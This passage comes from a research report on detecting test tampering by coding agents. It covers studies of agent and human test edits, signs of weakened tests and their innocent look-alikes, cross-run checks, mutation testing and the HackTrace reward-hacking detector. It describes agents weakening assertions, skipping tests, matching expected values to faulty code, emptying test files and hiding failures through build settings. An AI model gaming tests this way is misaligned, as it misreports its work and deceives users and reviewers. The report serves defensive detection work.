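Kim and colleagues also sampled 349 disabled tests and looked for the reasons in commit messages, code comments and bug reports. Two researchers classified the cases independently, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.7. In the largest group, about 41%, developers disabled the tests because they were failing. In 81 cases the developers were working on a bug at the time, and in seven they had decided not to fix the problem. They later re-enabled only about 31% of the tests in this group.

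Flaky tests accounted for 42 cases, and developers re-enabled only seven of them. Diagnosing an intermittent failure can take a long time, while disabling the test immediately stops it from interrupting other work. Flakiness is therefore a plausible reason to skip a test but also a convenient excuse, so an agent's claim that a test is flaky still needs to be checked with the reruns described earlier.

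Developers also disabled tests for reasons that had little to do with hiding a failure. They disabled 62 tests while adding or improving a feature, and later re-enabled 30 of them. In Flink, a system for processing data streams, a comment beside some disabled tests read "TODO activate this test after logging retrieval has been added". Another 24 tests needed manual setup, such as a secret key or a database, and 13 took too many resources to run every time. In 14 cases, a test class had inherited tests that it did not need. The researchers found no explanation for 32 tests, so a missing reason is weak evidence of misconduct.

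A link to an issue is a common sign of an honest skip, but the skip may no longer be justified. Of the 141 sampled tests that stayed disabled, 68% related to an issue that developers had already fixed, 10% related to an unresolved issue, and 22% had no documentation in the project's issue tracker. A detector that accepted any issue number as an explanation would accept most of these skips, including those whose issue had been fixed.

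Moving tests to another framework can look like skipping them. *Studying Test Annotation Maintenance in the Wild* (Kim, Tsantalis and colleagues, 2021) found 23,936 changes to test annotations, the markers that control how a Java harness treats a test, in 82,810 commits from 12 projects. Some of these changes came from framework moves. A move from TestNG to JUnit 4, for example, can replace one marker on a class with separate markers on its methods. The program that traced disabled tests sometimes misclassified this as a skip. Comparing the lists of tests that the harness ran before and after the move would avoid the error.

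### Which signs carry over to agents

None of these studies measures how often people tamper with tests. Commits record what changed but seldom why, and even tests that developers disabled because of failures are not clear examples of tampering. Maintainers usually have the authority to disable a test in their own project, and many intend to return to it. An agent that makes the same edit to finish its task may not have that authority. Human commit histories can supply mostly innocent edits for estimating a detector's false alarm rate, but the examples of tampering needed to measure recall must come from elsewhere.

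The link between deleted tests and removed code in the human data carries over well to agents, provided that the task called for the removal. An agent asked to repair a function could instead delete both the function and its test, which would match the most regular pattern in the human data. A reviewer can distinguish this from an honest clean-up by checking the issue description. If the tested code remains and the old test fails on it, the deletion deserves review whether a person or an agent made it.

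A developer who cites an issue is usually pointing colleagues to a shared record, but an agent can easily invent a plausible issue number and put it in a comment. An agent's reference is therefore useful evidence only if someone checks it. The detector should confirm that the issue existed before the run, is still open and describes the relevant failure. An older issue about the same intermittent failure would support a skip fairly strongly. An issue that the agent opened during the run is only the agent's own report of its edit.

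How long a test stays disabled is of little use for judging an agent's run. Human developers often disable a test in one commit and restore it weeks later, so a skip that looks bad at first may be temporary. An agent's task may end within the hour, and the agent will not return to the test unless someone gives it another task. A comment promising to re-enable the test is therefore weaker evidence that the skip is temporary when it comes from an agent than when it comes from a developer who remains on the project. The reviewer has to judge the skip as it stands when the agent hands over the work.

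## How coding agents change tests in real projects

Human test edits can stand in for an agent's honest work only if agents edit tests in much the same way. Milanese and colleagues checked this for 114,134 pull requests that 391 Java projects merged between January 2025 and April 2026. Of these, 18,375 had some sign that a coding agent took part, and the other 95,759 had none. Nearly all the agent pull requests involved Codex, Claude Code or GitHub's Copilot. Most of the projects were small, with a median of three pull-request authors and 28,000 lines of Java.

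The studies in this section describe ordinary test edits by coding agents, which a detector must not flag. None of them counts cases of tampering, because a merged change rarely shows what the user permitted.

### Why the project matters

Milanese and colleagues found that, across all projects combined, 60.1% of agent pull requests and 59.4% of human ones changed test code. Within projects, the difference was clear. Their statistical model let both the baseline rate and the gap between agents and people vary by project, and adjusted for the size of the change. For a 50-line change in a typical project, it predicts that 56.4% of agent pull requests and 43.8% of human ones touch tests. The odds of touching tests (the chance that a pull request does divided by the chance that it does not) are therefore about 1.29 for agents and 0.78 for people. This is an odds ratio of 1.65, where 1 would mean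 no difference.

Pooling hid this gap because agents did more of their work in projects that change tests less often. With invented numbers, the effect can even reverse the result:

| Pull requests that change tests | People | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Project that tests a lot | 800 of 1,000 (80%) | 90 of 100 (90%) |
| Project that tests little | 20 of 100 (20%) | 300 of 1,000 (30%) |
| Both projects pooled | 820 of 1,100 (75%) | 390 of 1,100 (35%) |

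Agents can change tests more often than people within each project, yet far less often when the projects are pooled. The real data showed milder reversals, such as in how often pull requests that touched tests changed only tests. Overall, 15.2% of the agents' pull requests did so, compared with 16.6% of the people's, but within projects the odds were 1.35 times as high for agents.

A changing mix of agents can mislead in a similar way. *Do Autonomous Agents Contribute Test Code?* (Haque, Ingale and Csallner, 2026) analyzed AIDev, a public dataset of agents' pull requests on GitHub. The share of pull requests that added or modified a test file rose from 31% in January 2025 to 52% in July. But all of January's pull requests came from one agent, Devin, whose rate stayed near a third throughout. By July, about 69% came from Codex, so the overall figure mostly reflected Codex's own rate, which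 had risen from 31% in May to 58%.

Even a sound average across projects may not fit a particular one. Milanese and colleagues estimate that agents change tests more often than people do in about 70% of projects, and they expect the odds ratio comparing agents with people to lie between 0.24 and 11.33 in most projects. A detector's baseline for normal agent behaviour should therefore come from the project it monitors, if that project has enough history.

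### More new tests, less maintenance

Agents added tests more often than people did, but modified and deleted them less often. The table gives the odds ratios from Milanese and colleagues, followed by the percentage-point differences in brackets. A test counts as linked if it calls a method that the same pull request changed.

| Agents compared with people | Pull request changes only tests | Linked tests | Unlinked tests beside code changes |
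|---|---|---|---|
| Add a test | 1.50 (+6.6) | 1.56 (+8.8) | 1.58 (+10.4) |
| Modify a test | 0.70 (−6.5) | 0.76 (−4.7) | 0.73 (−7.9) |
| Delete a test | 0.51 (−3.5) | 0.77 (−0.9) | 0.61 (−2.5) |

One possible reason is that an agent can write a new test from the current code change, but to revise an old one it must work out what the test was meant to check. Developers may also ask agents for new tests more often than for maintenance. The study tested neither explanation.

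The gap in deletions between agents and people was smallest for linked tests. This fits the idea that agents delete tests mainly when a code change requires it, such as when the tested code is removed, though Milanese and colleagues did not confirm that the tested methods had been removed. Among pull requests that changed both code and tests, 4.6% of those by agents deleted an unlinked test, compared with 7.2% of those by people. These deletions were even rarer in changes of under 100 lines. It is therefore unusual for an agent to delete an unlinked test while fixing a small bug, though it may have a good reason.

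Test removals were also rare in pull requests that tried to make software faster. *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,259 such pull requests by agents, drawn from AIDev. Of these, 472 (37%) changed a test file, and human coders judged only three of those to have removed tests. The removal rate is higher when measured by file, as agents removed 123 of the 2,223 test files they touched, or about 6%. But two pull requests accounted for 76 of those removals, so the per-file rate mostly reflects a few very large changes.

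Of the performance fixes that touched tests, 44% modified existing test cases, even though a faster function should normally return the same results as before. The type of task alone therefore does not reliably show whether an edit is suspicious.

New tests need some scrutiny too, because an agent can remove a strict test and add a loose one. Qi and colleagues describe a test that Copilot added to Rsbuild, a tool for building web applications. The test allows 100 milliseconds for an operation that took about 41 microseconds before the fix, so the code could become 2,000 times slower and still pass. Adding the test didn't weaken the test suite, since no stricter test existed before, but a detector that counted every new test as an improvement would overvalue it.

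In the Java projects, Milanese and colleagues found that 6.4% of the tests agents added had no assertion or similar check, compared with 10.6% of the tests people added. The count left out assertions in helper methods, so people's use of those may explain part of the difference.

### Changes to assertions

Editing an assertion is closer to tampering than adding a test is. In a typical project, agents removed or rewrote at least one assertion in 14.0% of the tests they modified, about the same as people (13.9%). The odds ratio was 1.01 (95% confidence interval 0.85 to 1.20), so a modest difference in either direction is possible. Agents added or rewrote assertions somewhat more often than people did, in 23.5% of modified tests compared with 19.6%.

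Milanese and colleagues count an edited assertion as one removal and one addition, whether the new version is stricter or looser. Runs B and C, which both replace 1.5 with 1500, would therefore look identical in their data. Still, the similar rates suggest that a detector that flags every changed assertion would flag about one in seven modified tests from both honest agents and people.

Rating the strength of assertions by their form does not solve the problem. *Beyond Test Presence* (Jhanglani, Desai and colleagues, 2026) used a program to rate assertions this way in Python test files from AIDev. The program rates a comparison with an exact value as strong and a check that a variable is merely true as weak. It rated 88.1% of people's assertions and 85.37% of agents' assertions as strong. But it could not classify 11.58% of agents' assertions, compared with 1.46% of people's, and this difference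 is more than enough to account for the gap in strong ratings. The rating also does not depend on whether the expected value is right, so a comparison with 1500 is rated as strong as a comparison with 1.5, whichever value is correct.

#### Tests that lose every check

The clearest sign of weakening in the Java data is a modified test that had at least one check before the pull request and none after. Checks include assertions, declarations of expected exceptions, and verifications that the program called a mock as intended. Agents removed every check from 458 of the 57,858 tests they modified (0.79%), while people did so in 1,658 of 336,752 (0.49%).

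Pooled across projects, agents weakened tests 1.6 times as often as people, but the comparison within projects gave an odds ratio of 0.008 for a typical project, which would mean agents did so far less often. Neither figure is a reliable summary. Most pull requests did not strip any test of all its checks, while a few stripped many tests, and the model could not estimate this variation between pull requests. The estimates also varied between projects. Agents stripped tests of their checks more often than people in an estimated 22% of projects. The confidence interval for the odds ratio was entirely above 1 in seven projects and entirely below 1 in none.

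Milanese and colleagues therefore decline to say which group weakens tests more. They also did not inspect individual cases, some of which may have harmlessly moved checks into a helper method. A test can also become much weaker without losing every check, as happened in run B.

In both groups, fewer than 1% of modified tests lost every check. For a detector, this rarity matters more than how the groups compare, because it makes the loss of every check a much more selective sign than a changed assertion. A detector that used this sign would first need to follow calls into helper methods, and it might still raise many alarms at once in a few projects.

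### Golden files and mocks

Golden files can change in bulk for good reasons. In the performance fixes, 85% of the test files that Codex touched already existed and were modified, compared with 57% for Copilot. Most of these edits regenerated golden files in one project, the programming language Mochi. In one case, Codex made Mochi's virtual machine use separate instructions for whole numbers and decimals, and the only test change was to replace instruction names in six golden files, for example "Add" with "AddInt".

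The program's output had changed on purpose, so the old golden files were out of date. Regenerated files can also preserve a fault, so a reviewer has to check their differences against the change the task called for. That is easy here, because every difference should be one of the new instruction names. It is much harder when a fix rewrites thousands of lines of output. Qi and colleagues count 70 Codex fixes that consisted entirely or partly of adapting existing tests to new code, 44 of them in Mochi. The pattern may therefore reflect how that project tests its compiler more than how Codex works in general.

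Mocks limit what a test can detect. Hora and Robbes (2026), in *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, searched 1.25 million commits from 2025 in Python, JavaScript and TypeScript projects. They looked in test files for new names containing words such as "mock", "stub" or "fake". Among commits that changed tests, 36% of those by agents added a mock, compared with 26% of the rest.

These figures pool all the projects, and the gap is smaller within individual projects. In 179 projects with at least 50 agent commits, the median shares were 36% for agents and 28% for others, which the researchers class as a small effect. In 282 projects with 10 to 49 agent commits, the median shares were 27% and 24%, a negligible effect. Milanese and colleagues detected no difference in how often new Java tests create mocks, but their estimate was imprecise and they counted only mocks created inside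 the test itself.

Both agents and people routinely add mocks, so a new mock is a weak sign of tampering. A mock that replaces a real component in an existing test deserves more attention, especially if the test was failing. Neither study counted those replacements separately.

### Tests that pass but are out of date

Agents rely heavily on failing tests to find what to edit. *Breaking, Stale, or Missing?* (Shang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 314 commits from ten Java projects in which developers had changed code and tests together. The researchers kept the new code, restored the old tests and asked agents to update the tests without changing the program. They then compared the agents' test changes with the developers'.

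The study covered old tests that failed on the new code, stale tests that still passed but no longer properly checked the updated behaviour, and new behaviour that had no test yet. In jsoup, a library for reading web pages, one test became stale after developers changed how the library indents text. The test stripped out line breaks before comparing results, so it passed whatever the layout. The developers rewrote it to compare the formatted text directly.

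The researchers scored each agent by F1, which combines precision and recall and is high only if both are high. Precision is the share of the agent's changes that matched the developers' changes, and recall is the share of the developers' changes that the agent also made. The scores are averages over seven combinations of coding agent and language model.

| Situation | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Old test fails | 59.9% |
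| New test needed | 52.9% |
| Old test passes but is stale | 35.8% |

All seven combinations did worst on stale tests, finding only about 42% of them on average. According to Shang and colleagues, the agents ran the tests and fixed what failed. A stale test produces no error message to act on, whichever model the agent uses. Newer models have since replaced those in the study and may do better.

The new code in this benchmark was assumed to be correct, so editing a failing test until it passed was the right response. Success at repairing tests is therefore weak evidence of whether an agent would first check if the code was wrong, as it needed to in run B.

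The results are also a reason not to treat unnecessary test edits as suspicious. More than half of the agents' changes did not match anything the developers changed, even though the agents had no faulty code to hide. Some of the extra changes may have been reasonable, since the instructions asked for good coverage of the new code and the developers' solution was not the only possible one.

An agent that leaves a stale test alone is not tampering, but if faulty code passes as a result, the user is misled just as much. A detector that looks only at edited tests would miss this case.

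### What merged changes leave out

The Java data includes only merged pull requests, so it omits tests that agents weakened in pull requests that reviewers rejected. If a reviewer asked for a correction before merging, only the corrected test appears. The true rate at which agents weaken tests may therefore be higher than these figures.

Merging is also weak evidence that anyone checked the tests. In the Java data, the median time to merge was 0.6 hours for agent pull requests and 9.7 hours for human ones. Among the performance fixes, Qi and colleagues found 306 that the person running the agent had also merged. Of these, 209 were merged within an hour, and 97% of those 209 had no human comments. The team also re-ran 30 merged fixes and found that 14 changed the program's behaviour in ways the description did not mention. A set of untampered examples built from merged agent work will therefore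 probably contain some bad edits.

Agents' work is counted as human when it carries no identifying mark, which makes the comparison between agents and people less reliable. Errors of this kind often make two groups look more alike than they are, but Milanese and colleagues do not assume they had that effect here, because agents may leave marks more often in some projects or on some kinds of task.

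The final changes also do not show how the tests reached their final state. Haque and colleagues measured how often someone changed test files again between an agent's first submission of a pull request and its closing. This happened in 4% of Codex's pull requests with tests, 34% of Claude Code's, 45% of Copilot's and 59% of Devin's. The researchers could not reliably tell whether the agent or a person made the later changes. They also excluded deleted test files, so these figures leave out cases where an agent deleted a failing test file during review.

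## Comparing the tests before and after the agent's work

In the Java data, 60% of the agent pull requests changed tests, so a useful detector has to examine what changed inside the tests instead of flagging every changed test. It needs a copy of the repository from before the agent began and another from the end of its run. It can then list the edits that may have weakened a test, run the old and new tests on both the old and new code, and plant faults to measure how much less strict a test has become.

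### Matching the old and new tests

The program first parses both versions of each test file into a syntax tree, which represents code as nested parts instead of lines of text. Suppose an agent edits the test for `parse_number` like this:

```
# before
def test_decimal_comma():
    assert parse_number("1,500") == 1.5

# after
def test_comma():
    assert parse_number("1,500") > 0
```

In the old tree, the assertion compares a call to `parse_number` with the number 1.5, using the operator "equals". In the new tree, the call is the same, but the operator is "greater than" and the number is 0. Edits to spacing and comments do not change a Python syntax tree, so the program ignores them when it compares the trees. The program has to recognise every form an assertion can take. Jhanglani and colleagues describe a search for calls to functions such as `assertEquals`, but that search alone would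 miss the plain `assert` statement above, which is not a function call. If a file no longer parses, the program should report this separately, because none of the tests in it can run.

The next step is to match each old test with its new version. *Automated Test Case Repair Using Language Models* (2024), which trained language models to repair broken Java tests, matched methods by their full names, including the package, class and argument types. If a name had changed, the researchers chose the most similar name in the same class, using a measure that gives extra weight to names that begin the same way. That extra weight helps little in Python, where most test names begin with `test_`. Searching only one class also misses tests that developers have moved to another class, as happened in Gson. A second pass can compare the bodies of the unmatched tests, looking for the same calls with the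 same inputs. An old test that still has no match counts as deleted.

The program then pairs the assertions within each matched test. *SpecGuard* (2026), a system for finding faulty coding tasks, instructs a language model to pair two assertions only if they really correspond, to mark an assertion that exists in only one version as absent from the other, and to ignore identical ones. Pairing matters because a count of removed and added assertions, like that of Milanese and colleagues, does not show whether a rewritten check is looser. The program should also follow calls to helper methods before it reports a lost assertion.

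### Signs of weakening and their innocent look-alikes

| Sign | Example | Innocent change that looks the same |
|---|---|---|
| Removed assertion | The check on "1,500" disappears | The check moved to a helper or another test |
| Changed expected value | 1.5 becomes 1500 | The required number format changed, as in run C |
| Looser comparison | "Equals 1.5" becomes "greater than 0" | Rounding differs between machines, so the test now allows a tiny difference |
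| Broader expected exception | A test that required a `ValueError` accepts any error | Supported versions of a library raise different errors |
| New skip | A failing test gets a skip marker | The test needs an operating system that the machine does not have |
| Raised timeout | One second becomes ten | The limit only stops hung tests, and the CI machine is slow |
| Added mock | A stand-in for `parse_number` always returns 1.5 | The test depended on an unreliable outside service |
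| Regenerated golden file | A stored report now contains 1500 | The task changed the report's format |

Some of these edits loosen the test regardless of what the issue asked for. If the old test required a result of 1.5 and the new one requires any result above 0, the new test still accepts 1.5 but also accepts every other positive number. Changing the expected value from 1.5 to 1500 replaces the requirement instead of loosening it, because each version rejects the value that the other accepts. A program can detect that the requirement changed, but it cannot determine from the syntax whether the change was right.

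*FrogNano* reports the same difficulty in reviewing agent runs for reward hacking. In the clearest cases, the agent had removed assertions or made a test accept a strictly larger set of outputs. About five judgments were uncertain because the agent had written an equally strict expected value that matched its own genuine fix, which differed from the developers'. In those cases, the agent may simply have misunderstood the task.

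In one of their examples, from the mathematics library SymPy, the old test required an error when a program called the function `Min` with no arguments. The agent replaced this with a check for an infinite value. A detector would report a removed exception check, but the new test was correct because the developers' own fix had deleted that error.

The name and form of an assertion also don't reliably indicate its strength. Jhanglani and colleagues rate `assertTrue(is_valid(x))` as strong, although its strength depends entirely on what `is_valid` does. An agent could weaken that test by editing the function without changing the assertion.

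*ProgramBench* (2026), a benchmark in which language models rebuild programs from scratch, uses an automatic checker to find weak assertions. Its examples include a test that checks only whether the program exited without an error, one that accepts either of two outputs, and one that looks for a single asterisk in the output. Another wraps its assertions in code that catches and ignores every exception, including those Python raises when an assertion fails. That test passes even when its assertions fail, and a detector that only counted assertions would find none missing.

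Other weak checks are harder to recognise from their form. In one *FrogNano* run, the agent wrote a new test for the machine-learning library scikit-learn that required every threshold to be at most 1 or at least 0, which is true of any number. The agent should have written "and" instead of "or", and the researchers acknowledge that this may have been an honest mistake.

For skips, the program should check whether the test existed before the run. The *FrogNano* rules ignore skip markers in temporary tests that the agent wrote for itself, since skipping them removes no check from the project. For mocks, the program should identify the component being replaced. Mocking a payment service is ordinary, but mocking the function that the agent was supposed to repair leaves the repair untested. Golden files often contain plain text or data, so the program should compare their contents directly instead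 of using a syntax tree. *The Verification Horizon* includes both golden files and fixtures in its definition of oracle tampering, and a comparison limited to test functions would miss changes to either.

On their own, rules like these can raise many false alarms. The *FrogNano* rules selected 546 of 2,499 runs, and a language model reviewing those runs confirmed reward hacking in only 31, or 5.7%. Many of the rules looked for other behaviour, such as reading the project's history, so this figure does not measure the precision of the eight signs in the table. But *FrogNano* lists ordinary additions of regression tests among the common false alarms. A weakening sign is therefore better used to select a test for further checks than to decide whether the agent tampered with it.

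### The cross-run check

The cross-run check separates the effect of the test edit from that of the code edit. The reviewer pairs the old and new versions of the matched test with the old and new versions of the code, and runs all four combinations. "Old" means the snapshot from before the agent began, and "new" means the snapshot at the end.

| Combination | Run B | Run C |
|---|---|---|
| Old test on old code | Fails | Passes |
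| Old test on new code | Fails | Fails |
| New test on old code | Passes | Fails |
| New test on new code | Passes | Passes |

In run B, the edited test passes on the unrepaired code, so the test edit alone turned the failure into a pass. This remains true if the agent also rewords `parse_number` without changing its behavior, to look as if it had worked on the problem. In run C, the edited test fails on the unrepaired code, so the pass depends on the agent's code change.

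Neither pattern shows for certain whether the agent tampered with the test. Suppose the code had correctly returned 1.5 from the start, but the old test expected 15 because of a typo. An agent that corrected the test would produce the same four results as run B. An agent asked only to make `parse_number` faster could break its handling of commas and then change the expected value to 1500. That would be tampering, but it would produce the same four results as run C. The check does narrow the reviewer's question to whether the old expected value was wrong (run B's pattern) or whether the task called for the new behaviour (run C's pattern).

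A trusted solution can answer both questions, and many benchmarks have one. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) runs each test on faulty code and on reference code that is free of the fault:

| Result on faulty code | Result on reference code | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Fails | Passes | Fault-revealing |
| Passes | Fails | Fault-enforcing |
| Passes | Passes | Weak |
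| Fails | Fails | Invalid |

The edited test in run B is fault-enforcing, because it accepts 1500 and would reject a correct repair. The test in run C is fault-revealing, because it rejects the old result and accepts the new one. Ordinary projects usually have no reference solution, since the agent's job is to write it. Even in a benchmark, a test can fail on the reference code because the agent chose a different but reasonable design.

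Researchers also use a shorter version of the cross-run check to find genuine repairs in project histories. The test-repair study required the old test to pass on the old code and fail on the new code, and the new test to pass on the new code. Run C would qualify as a repair, but run B would not, because its old test was failing before the agent began. A dataset built this way therefore contains no edits with run B's pattern, honest or dishonest, so it can't be used to estimate how often developers make such edits for good reasons.

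### Where the cross-run check breaks

Refactoring, which means restructuring code without changing what it does, can produce misleading failures. If an agent renames `parse_number` to `parse_amount` and updates the test, the old test fails on the new code and the new test fails on the old code. The four results match run C, even though the required behaviour has not changed. Reviewers can avoid mistaking the rename for a change in behaviour by recording why each test failed, because a missing function produces a different error from a failed assertion. In Python, one missing name in a test file's imports can stop every test in that file from loading. A reviewer can sometimes add a temporary alias for the old name and run the tests again.

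Old versions of a project may not run. The test-repair study excluded 91,059 of its initial 198,210 test edits (46%) because the old test did not pass on the old code. The researchers attributed 33% of those failures to missing or incompatible dependencies, 23% to errors in the program and 16% to errors in the tests, and could not explain the rest. The check should work more often on an agent's run, because the old code is recent and the agent has usually run the tests in the same environment.

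A new test can also pass on the old code for innocent reasons. *The Quality of Claude AI-authored Python Tests Is Not Weaker Than Human-authored* (2026) checked tests by undoing the code change that came with them. Some still passed because they never reached the changed line. In another case, the old and new code behaved identically on the Python version in use. In a third, the test covered a simple case that the old and new code both handled correctly. A pass on the old code is much more suspicious if the test failed there before the agent edited it.

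Flaky tests can produce either pattern by chance. If a test fails one time in five regardless of the edits, and each result is independent, a single set of four runs has about a 2.6% chance of matching run B and the same chance of matching run C. Requiring three identical results for every combination reduces each chance to less than 2 in 100,000. *Treating Run-time Execution History as a First-Class Citizen* (2026) treats a result that changes while the code and test stay the same as a sign of instability. A reviewer who finds this in any of the four combinations should resolve it before interpreting the others.

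The most serious gap concerns tests that were already passing. If the code correctly returns 1.5 throughout, loosening "equals 1.5" to "greater than 0" leaves all four combinations passing, as a harmless edit would. When Shang and colleagues built their benchmark, they excluded about 5,600 commits after running the tests. In roughly half of these, the test edits had no measurable effect on test results or coverage, which the researchers took as a sign of reorganisation, comments or style changes. An edit that loosened a passing test could also have had no measurable effect.

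### Measuring lost strictness with planted faults

Mutation testing can reveal this kind of loss. A program adds small faults, called mutants, to working code one at a time and runs the tests on each. A test detects a mutant if it passes on the original code and fails on the altered code. The mutation score is the share of mutants that the tests detect.

For the loosened `parse_number` test, three planted faults are enough to show the difference:

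| Planted fault | Result for "1,500" | Old test: equals 1.5 | New test: greater than 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the comma | 1500 | Fails | Passes |
| Drop the digits after the comma | 1 | Fails | Passes |
| Reverse the sign | −1.5 | Fails | Fails |

The old test detects all three faults and the new one detects only the last, so the score falls from 100% to 33%.

This use of mutation testing is older than coding agents. *Mutation Testing as a Safety Net for Test Code Refactoring* (2015) proposed calculating the mutation score before and after developers reorganise their tests. If the reorganisation was correct, the score should stay the same. Comparing individual mutants is more reliable than comparing totals, because an edited test might stop detecting one fault and start detecting another, which leaves the total unchanged. *Dynamic Analysis can be Improved with Automatic Test Suite Refactoring*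 (2015) compared individual mutants on three Java projects after a tool had restructured their tests. The old and new tests detected the same 231 mutants and missed the same 61. A detector can make the same comparison when an agent claims only to have tidied the tests.

Coverage is a poor substitute for this measurement. *Covered Is Not Checked* (2026) switched off increasing shares of the assertions in eleven systems. The tests still executed the same code, so coverage did not change, but they detected fewer faults in all eleven. With every assertion off, they still detected 10.0% to 59.6% of the faults, mainly because some faults crashed the program. A test without assertions can therefore have a respectable mutation score, so a reviewer should compare the score with the old test's instead of with a fixed minimum.

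The score for a whole test suite could rise even though the agent had weakened an old test, because agents' new tests often detect many faults. Comparing each old test with its matched new version would still reveal the loss. In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) planted 1,962 faults in code that agents had successfully changed. The tests that the agents added detected 68.1% of the faults, compared with 45.6% for the existing regression tests in the same files and 77.1% for the benchmark's own tests for the tasks.

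A single crude mutant can expose some very weak tests. In one task from *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark that includes writing tests, the planted fault replaced the whole body of a mail-handling function with `return 0`. GPT-5.4 had written a test for messages that the program had already seen, for which the expected result was 0. All three of the test's assertions therefore passed even though the function's original code was gone.

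Mutation testing measures how strictly a test checks for the program's current behaviour, whether or not that behaviour is correct. The edited test in run B requires exactly 1500. That value is wrong, but the test would still detect almost any planted fault that changed the result. The old test was equally strict about the correct value, but it fails on the code before any fault is planted, so it has no valid score for comparison. Mutation testing therefore adds little in run B, where the cross-run check is most useful.

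The number of test runs is another limit, because every mutant needs at least one run of the old test and one of the new. Mutating only the code that the edited tests execute keeps this number manageable. Some mutants also leave the program's behaviour unchanged, and no correct test can detect those.

### HackTrace: a detector built on test edits

Jiang and colleagues tested how well a program could detect tampering from the edits. Their dataset, published in October 2026, contains 173,561 runs by Qwen3-8B, a small language model, on programming-contest problems. Each run had at most three rounds of writing code and receiving test results. In some runs the model could edit both the solution and the test file, and in others the test file was read-only.

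Every run has two labels. The attempt label is positive if the final files contain a shortcut, such as a weakened test or expected outputs copied into the solution. The success label also requires the work to pass the visible tests and fail at least one of the 12 hidden test cases. GPT-5.4 judged 136,900 of the runs. The researchers labelled the other 36,661 as innocent by rule, because those runs failed the visible tests and left the test file unchanged.

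The study's simplest edit detector that learned from examples was a logistic regression, which gives each feature a weight and adds the weighted features into a score. Its 15 features came from comparing the syntax trees of the old and new test files. Seven recorded the kind of edit, such as no change, formatting only, weakened cases or a file that no longer parsed. Another seven counted particular changes, including removed test cases, changed expected values, added cases and changes to the logic that ran the tests. The last recorded whether the edit was non-weakening. The researchers tested all their detectors on different problems from the ones used for training.

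The table compares this detector with four others at finding attempts.

| Evidence used | AUC, editable tests | AUC, read-only tests |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the test file changed | 0.920 | 0.500 |
| 15 syntax-tree features | 0.988 | 0.500 |
| Those features and 7 features of the solution | 0.991 | 0.973 |
| Internal states of the model, best single detector without a second pass | 0.981 | 0.997 |
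| Final files and internal states combined | 0.996 | 0.999 |

With read-only tests, the 15 features are the same in every run, so the detector can do no better than chance. The model could still cheat by copying the expected outputs into its solution. Most of the seven extra features measure signs of this, such as visible test outputs that appear word for word in the code. A detector for test edits and one for hard-coded answers therefore complement each other, and a good result from one is no evidence that the other kind of cheating is absent.

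The third row is the most relevant for someone who has only the repository. That detector found 93% of the attempts in runs with editable tests at a false positive rate of 1%, but only 45% at a rate of 0.1%.

The 15 features performed much worse on runs that passed the visible tests, the runs a user is most likely to accept. Their AUC there was 0.892, compared with 0.884 for checking whether the test file had changed. Only 17 problems had both honest and dishonest passes, so the difference is far too small to show that the detailed comparison helped. The high overall result comes mostly from separating failed attempts from honest failures.

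#### Why training on success misses failed attempts

Training on successful exploits instead of attempts made most of the detectors rank innocent runs as more suspicious than tampering ones. In runs with editable tests, the model made 11,003 attempts, but only 294 counted as successful exploits, so the success label marked the other 97% as innocent. This largely explains the reversed rankings, because a detector trained on thousands of weakened tests labeled innocent learns to treat a weakened test as evidence of innocence.

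In a random sample of 1,000 runs that the judge had not yet examined, the researchers found 104 shortcuts. In 99 of these, the model had emptied or gutted the test file without writing any solution. These runs failed the visible check because it required the test file to print "ALL PASS". A user would still want to know that an agent responds to a hard problem by emptying its tests.

Jiang and colleagues also considered whether the detectors had too few examples of successful test tampering, since nearly all the successful exploits in the full training set came from runs with read-only tests. They therefore trained two detectors on editable-test runs alone, with 294 positive examples whether the label was attempts or successes. One used the model's internal states from when it wrote its answer, and the other used those from when it was asked whether it had responded truthfully. Trained on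 attempts, the detectors reached AUCs of 0.94 and 0.99 at detecting attempts. Trained on successes, they reached 0.44 and 0.18.

The detectors trained on successes could still separate successful exploits from honest passes, with AUCs of 0.85 and 0.93. On failing runs, they did no better than chance at separating failed attempts from honest failures, with AUCs of 0.47 and 0.16. Leaving the failed attempts out of training, instead of labelling them innocent, helped only partly. A team that wants to detect tampering should therefore label it as tampering even when the tests still fail afterwards.

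#### How far the results carry over

The labels are not independent of the 15 features, because the judge, GPT-5.4, was given a category from the same syntax-tree comparison that produced the features. Some of the agreement between the labels and the features comes from this shared source. A human annotator, who did not see the judge's labels but used a language model to help read the code, agreed with the final labels on 97% of 305 runs. Five of the nine disagreements were edits to the test file that the annotator did not regard as shortcuts. This suggests that the labels are mostly sound, but the features still had an advantage from sharing a source with the judge.

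Such an advantage can easily mislead. An earlier version of the detector, which the researchers discarded, had one more feature, set only for runs that the judge had examined. With that feature, it reached an AUC of 0.883 on read-only tests, where the correct result was 0.500 because no test had changed.

The features also relied on information that would not be available in a real project. The researchers had planted wrong expected values in some test files, and the features counted changes to those values separately from changes to correct ones. A detector in an ordinary project cannot identify the wrong expected values from the files, and identifying them is the hardest part of telling run B from run C.

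Most of the work used one small model. The researchers repeated part of it with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, another small model, and again found that training on successes made detectors much worse at finding attempts. Both models worked on short contest problems with a single test file. In larger projects, agents add and repair tests legitimately, so checking whether a test file changed would raise many more false alarms than it did here.

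Both main prompts encouraged cheating with the phrase "by any means necessary", and the read-only prompt also said that printing the expected outputs counted as success. When the researchers removed this encouragement from the read-only prompt, the share of runs with shortcuts fell from 22% to 0.9%. With editable tests, shortcuts remained common without the encouragement. Detectors based on internal states flagged 1.5% to 3.0% of the honest runs in this setting, at thresholds that had flagged 1% of honest runs in the original data. A modest change in the instructions can therefore alter a detector's false alarm rate.

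Finally, the labels describe only the files at the end of each run. If the model had weakened a test in one round and restored it in the next, the run would have counted as innocent.

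## Checking build settings, shared test setup and CI

An agent can stop a test failure from being reported without editing the failing test. Suppose `parse_number` still wrongly returns 1500 and its test still expects 1.5, but the agent changes one line of the project's settings so the test harness no longer searches the test's folder. The remaining tests pass, and a detector that compares only test files finds no edit.

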